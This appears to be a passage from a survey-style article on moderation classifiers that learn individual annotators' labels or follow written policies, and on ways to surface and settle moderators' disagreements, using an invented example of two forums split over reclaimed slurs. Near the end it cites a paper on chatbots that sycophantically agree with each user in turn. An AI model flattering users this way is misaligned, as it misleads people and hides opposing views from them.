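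The runner-up did no training for this task. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) put ten examples of a person's past labels into the prompt of an existing language model and asked it to label a new item as that person would. With GPT-4o, the choice of examples made little difference. Examples similar to the new item gave an error of 0.294 on irony and 0.175 on sarcasm, while examples that reflected how often the person used each label gave 0.300 and 0.172. For a developer, the advantage is that a user can change the classifier's behaviour by editing ten labels, but every text needs a longer prompt.

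The model learned real habits of individual annotators this way. One of the four paraphrase annotators rated unrelated questions 0 where the others chose negative numbers, and the model did the same for that person only. A typical mistake was to predict that everyone would agree on items that looked simple. In one exchange, somebody recalled when the rupee was made of silver and a few small coins would last a day, and the reply was "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators considered this ironic. A model that tends to predict agreement on such items is least reliable on the texts for which a developer wanted personal answers.

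In the two four-person datasets, annotators had also written a reason for each label, and the best systems used these reasons. But the low errors came mostly from the annotators' past labels. When Ignatev and colleagues tested their method without the reasons, GPT-4o's error on paraphrases was 0.13 to 0.14, compared with 0.12 to 0.13 with them.

The winning system's developers found that examples of an annotator's labels brought large gains, while demographic information had a negligible effect. A smaller system did benefit from information about nationality and ethnicity, so the value of demographic information may depend on how much other information a model has. A developer who has users' past labels has little reason to collect their age or ethnicity as well.

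Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition provides no evidence about new users. Until a new user has labelled something, the classifier can only give a default answer, and the user should know that.

### Keeping the disagreement without the names

Sometimes the labels are anonymous, and the developer knows only that 60% of people called a comment toxic. A model can still learn these shares as soft labels, but it can't learn from them who holds which view. Suppose half of the labellers call each of two comments toxic. The same half may have objected to both, or each half may have objected to a different one. The soft labels are the same in both cases, but satisfying the users would take different classifiers in each. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same problem for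 preferences between chatbot answers, where infinitely many mixtures of opinion can produce the same shares.

Halpern and colleagues settle for a set of weighted scoring functions that matches the share of people who prefer each answer. If 60% of people prefer one answer, the functions that score it higher should have about 60% of the total weight. The set can be small. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, the expected squared gap between the set's share and the true share p would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, the typical gap is therefore no more than 10 percentage points, however many people there are. In practice, nobody can copy people's preferences exactly, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly matching set from the shares alone is computationally hard in general. They use an approximate method that adds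 one function at a time, each trained on the remaining error.

Users can choose among the functions in the set, even though the functions don't correspond to actual people. With a classifier, a new user could similarly label a few texts on which the members of the set differ, and the system would use the member that best matches those labels.

Keeping every rating can also help when the developer wants a single model for everyone. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers. They used the toxicity ratings to train seven language models to write less toxic text, and compared five ways of handling disagreement between raters.

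| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating per answer | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

The reduction with all ratings was 53% larger than with the majority rating. Part of the difference between the rows may come from the amount of data. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, so requiring agreement discarded most of the dataset. Comparing the majority with the average is fairer, since both produce one rating per answer, and the average did nearly as well as keeping all ratings. Majority voting seems to lose mostly the strength of people's opinions here. These models generate text, which GPT-4o-mini scored for toxicity, while a classifier has a different task. A lower average toxicity also doesn't show whether each rater would be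 satisfied.

### Classifiers that read a policy

The designs so far learn what a user wants from that user's labels. A *policy-conditioned classifier* instead takes a written policy as input along with the text, so it can give different answers under different policies. A user can change the classifier's behaviour by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

An ordinary language model can apply a written policy to some extent, but it may rely on its general sense of what hate speech looks like and make little use of the policy's wording. This shortcut works on the obvious cases because most policies agree about them. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) removes the shortcut with "contradictory example training". Each training example consists of a policy, a text and a label, and the same text appears with different labels under different policies. If half of the policies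 forbid a text and half allow it, a model that ignores the policy is wrong about that text half the time, however well it interprets the text.

They built the training data as follows:

1. They wrote a moderately strict policy for each of seven subjects, including hate speech, harassment and drug sales.
2. A language model rewrote the policy in different words with the same meaning.
3. SafetyKit, a labelling tool based on GPT-4, labelled the same texts under both wordings.
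4. People reviewed only the texts on which the two sets of labels differed, and revised the policy to remove the ambiguity.
5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.
6. They made four stricter or more permissive versions of each policy and, for some subjects, further versions with small changes, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups.

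This produced up to 25 policies per subject, all applied to the same texts. Chakrabarti and colleagues used them to train CoPE, a model with 9 billion weights that answers with a single 0 or 1. It can run on one consumer graphics card, and takes less than a fifth of a second per text on a data-centre chip.

They tested it on texts and policy versions that they had kept out of training. The table gives F1 scores.

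| Subject | CoPE | GPT-4o with the same policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, public dataset | 84% | 84% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

CoPE is a small model that keeps up with the much larger GPT-4o, which is a good result, though GPT-4o is now old. CoPE did less well on harassment, where about three in ten of the texts it flagged didn't violate the policy and it missed about two in ten violations. Chakrabarti and colleagues can't tell whether the data were inconsistent or the subject is harder. GPT-4o did even worse on harassment, finding only 17% of the violations because it flagged almost nothing.

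CoPE's developers ran these tests themselves, and the tests probably favour it. The hidden policies were versions of the ones it had trained on, in the same format. The reference labels came largely from SafetyKit, which had also helped to shape the policies. On the public hate-speech dataset, where neither advantage applied, CoPE and GPT-4o performed equally well. A developer could run a fairer test by using policies that users have written in their own style and having each user label the test texts.

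Several other models take a policy as input, including STAND-Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian. In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that works through the policy in several written steps before it returns a verdict. CoPE returns only the verdict, so a user who disagrees can't see which sentence of the policy to change.

### Written rules or example cases

Users can explain what they want through rules or through decided cases, and three studies from 2026 compare the two. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison. They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky according to its moderation policy, then gave general-purpose models either the written policy (about 3,000 words) or ten typical past decisions for each category of violation plus ten harmless posts.

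On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the cases. Only 2.7% of these posts, about 27, violated the policy, so the 0.01 difference is not meaningful. The open-weight model Gemma 4 scored 0.52 with the policy and 0.47 with the cases. Bluesky's moderation system scored 0.22 because it missed most of the violations. Using the cases was slower and more expensive because every request included dozens of posts with their images. Gemma 4 ran about 6.5 times more slowly, and the cost rose 2.7-fold for Gemini 3.5 and 32-fold for GPT-5.6.

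When the models received only the name and a short description of each category, they flagged far more posts than people did. Adding the policy's specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%. A user who writes only "no rude posts" should therefore expect many false alarms.

Majumdar and colleagues also tested models built for safety classification, which did worse than general-purpose ones on the random posts. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general model it derives from scored 0.44. Its training on a fixed list of harms might explain the gap. But Shieldstral, which was trained to follow changing policies, scored only 0.13, against 0.35 for its base model. It found nearly all the violations but flagged a third of all posts. Training a model on many policies evidently doesn't guarantee that it will follow a new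 one, though CoPE, which wasn't tested here, may do better.

Cases also let moderators change a policy without changing the model. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, that stores 40,000 labelled posts. For a new post, it finds the 16 most similar stored cases and returns the most common label among those that are similar enough. To change the policy, moderators relabel the affected cases.

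Lu and colleagues tried this on posts about conflict between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. A revised policy with new exceptions changed the labels of 20% of the posts. The table shows precision and recall, averaged over the four levels.

| Method | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Votes of stored cases | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| Model fine-tuned on labelled posts | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
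| Language model with the written policy only | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% |

The case system performed almost as well after the change, but someone had to relabel the affected posts in its library, about 8,000 if the changes were spread evenly. Editing a written policy takes minutes. The written policy performed badly even before the change, which suggests that these distinctions are hard to put into words. As with CoPE, the system's own developers ran the test. To serve several users, the same library could store each user's label for every case. The votes for each user would then come only from that user's labels, so one user's labels couldn't affect another's votes.

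Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, combined the two kinds of guidance. They gave two models a list of rules, with or without the five most similar past decisions, and asked which rule, if any, a text had broken. One test used Reddit, where every community has its own rules, so it is one of the closest existing tests of a single model that serves many groups.

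| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and cases | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| All Reddit communities in the test set | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate-speech rules | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Adding cases to the rules helped the model Jev in all three tests. It helped Laya much less, and in the large communities it made Laya slightly worse. Even the improved scores were modest. In the second test, half of the comments broke no rule, so a program that always answered "no rule broken" would have scored 50%. Jev scored below that with the rules alone and less than four points above it with the cases added. The gain was largest where the model had many related decisions to draw on or had to choose among 41 similar rules. A user who has both a policy and labelled texts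 should try them together and test whether the texts help their particular model.

### A policy has to be clear before a model can follow it

With a written policy, the difficulty moves from labelling texts to writing the policy. Contradictory example training works only if each policy gives one definite answer for each text. A rule such as "prohibit offensive content about protected groups" doesn't define "offensive", so a model has to rely on whatever meaning it learned in training. Chakrabarti and colleagues accept that highly subjective subjects may never reach the required agreement of 0.9. They think this could be an advantage because it forces people to spell out what they want.

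That is reasonable for a platform with a team of policy writers, but less convincing for these users, who often find out what they want only by labelling difficult examples. If Wang and colleagues had made all their participants use one clear definition of healthy food, the classifier could have followed it perfectly and still given most of them answers they didn't want.

The 0.9 threshold is also a weaker test of clarity than it sounds. Chakrabarti and colleagues define a clear policy as one that independent readers apply in the same way, but they tested this by comparing the labels that one automated tool gave under two wordings. If the tool fills a gap in the policy with the same assumption both times, its labels will agree despite the gap.

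Different models fill such gaps differently. Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 and another open-weight model, Qwen 3.5, which of the 177 rules and guidelines in Bluesky's policy supported each decision. The models cited much the same rules when they agreed on a label and tended to cite different ones when they disagreed. For posts that one model called rude and the other considered safe, the first cited the definition of rudeness and the second cited the exceptions. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in these cases, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.27. Replacing the model behind a policy-conditioned classifier can therefore change a user's results even if the policy stays the same.

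Before relying on a policy, a developer can give it to two people who haven't discussed it and have them label the same 100 borderline texts. The user who wrote the policy also labels those texts, using her own judgement without looking at it. If the two readers disagree, the policy is unclear. If they agree with each other but not with her, the policy is clear but doesn't describe her concept, and she can use the texts they labelled differently from her to find which sentences to rewrite.

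## Showing users where they disagree

A policy-conditioned classifier can give two users different answers, but they first have to know what they disagree about. A user who dislikes a label can't tell from the output whether the label is a mistake or reflects another user's preferences, but she can find out from a short report on the conflict.

### What a disagreement report contains

In an invented example, a platform uses one classifier to label comments on two forums "allow" or "remove". Forum A is a social forum for LGBTQ+ people. Forum B is a support group for people who have lived through homophobic abuse. Five moderators from each forum label the same 1,000 comments, a random sample from both forums, without seeing each other's answers. The majority decides their forum's label. The two forums' labels differ on 60 comments. CoAlign could help find comments like these, because its models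 keep differing on inputs that users dispute.

Two weeks later, the moderators label the 60 comments again, mixed with 60 that the forums had agreed on. This time the forums agree on 12 of the disputed comments, so the developer sets those aside as slips or weak preferences. Another eight quote an insult to complain about it. Forum B had judged the quoted words, while forum A had judged the whole comment. Once the developer explains that the question is about the whole comment, both forums allow all eight.

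That leaves 40 comments. The developer looks for what they have in common, either by reading them or by fitting an Annotator Policy Model to each forum's labels. Thirty of them contain a reclaimed slur, a former insult that members of a group now apply to themselves. Forum A allows these 30 comments and forum B removes them. The developer also needs to check the full sample, because a rule that fits every dispute could also fit hundreds of comments that nobody disputes. The full sample contains 34 comments with a reclaimed slur, so the rule that the forums disagree about reclaimed slurs covers 30 of the 40 disputes and wrongly predicts a dispute for only four other comments.

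| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | "Us queers have to stick together" |
| Labels | Forum A: allow (4 of 5 moderators). Forum B: remove (5 of 5) |
| Asked again after two weeks | All ten moderators gave the same answer |
| Rule that divides the forums | A allows slurs that writers apply to themselves, B removes them |
| Other inputs affected | 30 of 1,000 comments, or about 1,500 a month |
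| Classifier's current answer | Remove |

The monthly figure is based on an assumed 50,000 comments a month. The sample gives a rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.1% to 4.3%, so the true number could be from 1,050 to 2,150. Even the low end justifies a meeting, though the ten disputes that don't fit the rule may not justify one.

The report gives the split within each forum because a community rarely has one opinion. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) examines community members' differing attitudes to reclaimed language, starting from the hypothesis that they often disagree about whether text containing slurs is hate speech. Here, one of forum A's moderators sides with forum B. The last row shows that forum A currently bears the errors.

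### Predicting the verdict of a jury

Ten moderators can label 1,000 comments, but they can't label everything, and a large platform may want the views of far more than ten people. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, predict those views from labels that people have already given:

1. A model learns to predict how each labeller would rate a new comment. It combines information about the text, the individual labeller and the labeller's groups, such as gender, race and political affiliation. Film services predict a customer's ratings in a similar way.
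2. The operator decides who should sit on a jury, usually of 12. A seat can specify one characteristic or several, for example "a Black woman".
3. The system draws 100 random juries that fit this description and predicts every juror's rating.
4. It averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict, so a few unusual juries have little influence.
5. It shows the dissent next to the verdict. In one sample output, eight of 12 jurors vote "toxic", and 85% of the sampled juries reach the same verdict. The operator can also look up each juror's past labels and compare the juror with the rest of their group.

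The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. For example, men might rate a comment 0.6 on average and women 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 4 where an average above 1 counts as toxic. A jury of eight men and four women would average 0.9, so the comment would stay. With seven men and five women the average would be 0.975, and with six of each it would be 1.05. Replacing two men with women therefore reverses the verdict, and the operator should know that before relying on it.

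Gordon and colleagues tested the method on 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. An ordinary classifier's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 points on average. A version of their model given only the labellers' groups reduced this error to 0.81, and the full model reduced it to 0.61, so most of the gain came from information about individuals. Women disagree with each other too, so reserving a jury seat for a woman guarantees less than it seems to. The full model's error also varied less between groups. It was 0.65 for Black labellers and 0.62 for Asian labellers, compared with 1.12 and 0.83 for the ordinary classifier.

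They then asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could use 16 of the designs. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool of labellers. On average, they reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on divisive comments. Two random labellers disagreed 46.4% of the time on the reversed comments and 37.2% of the time on the others. But the comparison changed the prediction model as well as the jury, so a jury with the same make-up as the original pool might also have reversed some decisions. The moderators' choices may therefore account for only part of the 13.6%.

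Averaging also gives extra weight to people with extreme views. In this test, an average of 1 or more counted as toxic, so three jurors who rated a comment 4 could outvote nine who rated it 0.

The main objection is that somebody still has to choose the jury. Gordon and colleagues accept this, and note that an operator who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier. They recommend that platforms publish the make-up of their juries and let the people affected challenge it, but a challenge achieves little unless someone other than the operator can change the jury.

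Predicting people's views is also different from consulting them. The labellers each rated at least 20 comments, but they never saw the comment on which the system now counts their predicted vote. They can't ask what it meant or change their minds after hearing another juror. Gordon and colleagues leave deliberation out of their system and warn that platforms could use predicted juries to avoid blame for their decisions. For the two forums, a predicted jury could help sort thousands of new comments, but the developer can ask the ten moderators about the 40 that remain in dispute.

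### Putting the cases in front of people

*PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared editor in which a small group writes rules for a chatbot and can test them immediately. Each person has a private sidebar with sample conversations, where a language model answers according to the current draft. Anyone can move a conversation into the shared document for the others to see. If the group rewrites the chatbot's answer, the system suggests a rule that would have produced the new version.

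Twenty-two experts took part, 10 from mental health and 12 from law, in eight groups of two to four. Each group spent 25 minutes writing with PolicyPad and 25 minutes with a simpler editor. The researchers judged 51.9% of the rules written with PolicyPad to be new compared with published AI policies, and 18.2% of those written with the simpler editor. Novelty was hard to judge, since the two people who made the final decisions had an initial kappa of only 0.41. When experts rated policies written by other groups in their field, they agreed equally with policies from either editor.

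At the end, mental health experts still disagreed about whether a chatbot should ever act like a therapist, and some accepted this as a stopgap for people on long waiting lists. They also disagreed about how warm its tone should be before it has assessed the user. Lawyers still disagreed about whether the chatbot should suggest legal steps. The two professions also disagreed about empathetic answers, which mental health experts considered essential and lawyers considered undesirable.

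Some of these disagreements had never been discussed by the people who disagreed. The lawyers and the mental health experts worked in separate groups, so they never argued about empathy with each other. Within groups, participants rarely challenged one another, which Feng and colleagues think may have been out of politeness. Some participants who seemed to agree may therefore have disagreed.

Feng and colleagues suggest further sessions with cases chosen to target the remaining disagreements. For the two forums, a good pair would be "Us queers have to stick together" from a member and "You queers have to stick together" from a stranger. If forum B's moderators would remove both, they object to the word itself. If they hesitate to remove the first, their concern may be who uses the word and about whom, in which case the forums disagree less than their labels suggest.

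### Measuring disagreement about a written rule

Agreement on a rule could also hide the forums' conflict, since both would probably accept "remove hateful language" and then apply it differently. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure this kind of ambiguity by asking people to apply a rule to specific cases.

Each rater answers two questions about a case, whether the rule permits it and whether the rule prohibits it. "Yes" and then "no" gives a judgement x of 1, and the reverse gives 0. The same answer to both questions gives 0.5, which means that the rater can't tell how the rule applies. If x̄ is the average judgement, the ambiguity of the rule for that case is

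d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

This is 0 when everyone gives the same definite answer and 1 when the average is exactly 0.5. The rule's overall score is the average of d over all cases. For ℓ raters whose judgements have variance s², the score for one case divides exactly into two parts:

d = (4/ℓ) · Σₖ xₖ(1 − xₖ) + 4s²

The first part of d comes from raters who are undecided, and the second from differences between raters. Suppose four moderators apply "remove hateful language" to the comment in the report, and their judgements are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.625, so d is about 0.94. Of this, 0.25 comes from the undecided moderator and 0.69 from differences between moderators. If all four had been undecided, d would have been 1, all of it from the first part, and the forums would have needed clearer wording to find out whether they disagreed.

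Dong and colleagues also used a language model in place of human raters, which is much cheaper. They compared the results with people's judgements of 20 policies on free speech at universities, each applied to 20 real controversies by 30 people. The correlation between the two rankings was moderate, at 0.48, and the test covered only one topic. Scores are comparable only between rules that the same raters have applied to the same cases.

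Dong and colleagues found no sign that ambiguous proposals attracted more support across opposing groups in four online consultations in Taiwan and Austria, although people sometimes defend vague wording on those grounds. In data from a British experiment, ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, while the share of people who disagreed hardly changed. These results are correlations, and the ambiguity scores came from simulated raters. Still, based on these results, the forums have little reason to expect a vague rule to satisfy both sides.

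Where many parties are involved, a map can show who disagrees with whom and why. Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Sees the Risk?*, draw each party as a bubble, which grows with the number of its conflicts, and join conflicting parties with lines. Each party's reasons take the form "IF these considerations apply, DESPITE those". The software looks for pairs in which one party's IF resembles the other's DESPITE. The two forums would fit this pattern well:

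- Forum A allows a comment IF the writer applies the slur to themselves, DESPITE the word's history as an insult.
- Forum B removes a comment IF it contains a word with a history as an insult, DESPITE the writer applying it to themselves.

Members of both forums have noticed the same two facts but disagree about which matters more. Knowing this before a discussion is useful because neither side needs to point out either fact to the other.

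The conflict rates that Yadav and colleagues report are less useful. They found conflicts over 20 of 30 risks for a fraud detector, 10 of 47 for a medical assistant and 14 of 25 for a self-driving vehicle. In each case, a language model invented the eight or nine parties and judged the risks from their points of view. A risk counted as a conflict if even one party differed from the rest, and a party's concern about a risk counted only if it appeared in every paraphrase that produced any risks. A single erratic answer could therefore create a conflict. Dong and colleagues warn that simulated raters can make it look as if somebody consulted the people affected by a decision, and their warning applies to these maps too.

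### How many disagreements discussion settles

Discussion can settle every disagreement when people share a task and have to produce one answer. In *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), two annotators judged whether explanatory notes written for some social media posts also applied to others. They disagreed on 48 of 186 note-post pairs and resolved all 48 by talking. In 13 cases, someone had misread the text, and in 14 they had differed on whether the post made a factual claim. Half of the 48 cases involved only two notes, so a developer who groups disputes before a meeting may be able to settle many of them with a few decisions. But unlike the moderators of the two forums, neither annotator had a personal stake in the answers.

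Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, made it easier for workers to keep disagreeing. They recruited 316 online workers to decide whether product reviews were sarcastic, or whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. Workers who disagreed met in groups of three, two against one, and exchanged written arguments in two rounds. Each then privately chose a final label or "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if all three agreed on one of the two original labels.

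Of the 308 groups in the analysis, 102 had lost a member and consisted of two people who disagreed. Among the three-person groups that the researchers compared, roughly half ended with everyone accepting the original majority's label. The rest either stayed divided or moved to the dissenter's label. Groups were less likely to agree if members blamed the dispute on personal taste, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence in the text. They were also less likely to agree when members wrote similar amounts. Schaekermann and colleagues found this surprising, though a long exchange between equally active people may indicate a hard case.

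These results probably overstate how often people would agree without an incentive, because the workers expected a $0.50 bonus for each case the whole group answered correctly. On the factual task, discussion also made individual answers more accurate, but just showing workers that others disagreed did not.

*Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a workflow that gives people more context for unclear items and has them discuss disputed ones. Among the 10% of online comments with the most uncertainty about toxicity, ambiguity fell by 25.7% but disagreement by only 11.2%. The discussions were simple, and a format designed for the task might work better. For the forums' 30 comments, where everybody understood the question and each person gave the same answer both times, discussion seems more likely to explain the disagreement than to resolve it.

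### Choosing what to do next

If the moderators still disagree after seeing the report, they have several options.

| Option | What it would mean for the two forums | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss | Moderators compare pairs of similar comments | Takes time, and some people may give in out of politeness |
| Vote | All ten moderators vote on one rule | The losing side gets the wrong answer every time |
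| Narrow a concept | Forum B asks for removal only in its own threads | Forum B gives up part of what it wanted |
| Answer by user | The classifier allows the comments in A and removes them in B | Doesn't work on pages that both forums read |
| Abstain or pass to a person | A moderator decides each case | Causes work and delay, and the moderator still has to choose |

Researchers most often settle disagreements by majority vote. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counts 48 that did so. In the example, four of the five moderators in forum A want to allow self-applied slurs, while the other one and all five moderators in forum B want to remove them. A joint vote would remove the slurs from both forums by six to four, even though most of forum A's moderators want to allow them. Answering separately for each user avoids this, since comments in one forum mostly concern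 that forum's members.

Passing cases to a person is practical only if there aren't too many. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) counts the quarter of comments that annotators disagree on most as needing human review. On a platform with 50,000 comments a month, that cut-off would send 12,500 to moderators, while the report's rule would send about 1,500. The platform would also have to decide which forum's moderators review them, and that choice could settle most of the outcomes in advance.

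### Whether to leave a disagreement unresolved

Leaving a disagreement open preserves judgements that a majority label would erase. In the hate-speech data behind *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, annotators disagreed on 67.9% of the test posts labelled "offensive" but only 35.5% of those labelled "normal". In 42.6% of the disputed posts, they chose only between "offensive" and "hate speech", so they agreed that the post was bad but differed about how bad. A majority label removes opinions mainly where the answer depends on what someone considers serious harm. Keeping every label also lets a platform revise its decision later without asking everyone again.

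*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that a chatbot that agrees with each user in turn can seem to respect many views while nobody ever meets an opposing one. A classifier whose answers depend on the user could have the same effect, because both forums would get the labels they want and neither would learn that the other objects. This is a further reason to give both forums the report, even after the platform has stopped the errors.

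However, a deployed classifier has to do something with each comment while people disagree. Leaving disputed comments up until the forums reach a decision gives forum A what it wants in the meantime, while hiding them favors forum B. The forum that benefits from the default has little reason to finish the discussion, and the question can stay open for years. Commenters also need to know which rules apply to them.

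The arguments for leaving a disagreement open mostly concern the labels, while the arguments against concern the classifier's output. A platform can therefore keep both forums' labels in its data and still choose one output for each page, recording who made the choice and when they will review it. This doesn't make the choice any fairer. Suppose that 300 of the 1,500 comments each month also appear on a front page that both forums read. Forum A would allow these comments and forum B's moderators would remove them, so the platform overrides one forum whether it leaves them up or takes them down. Hiding them behind a warning gives neither forum what it asked for, though it may be the outcome both mind least.
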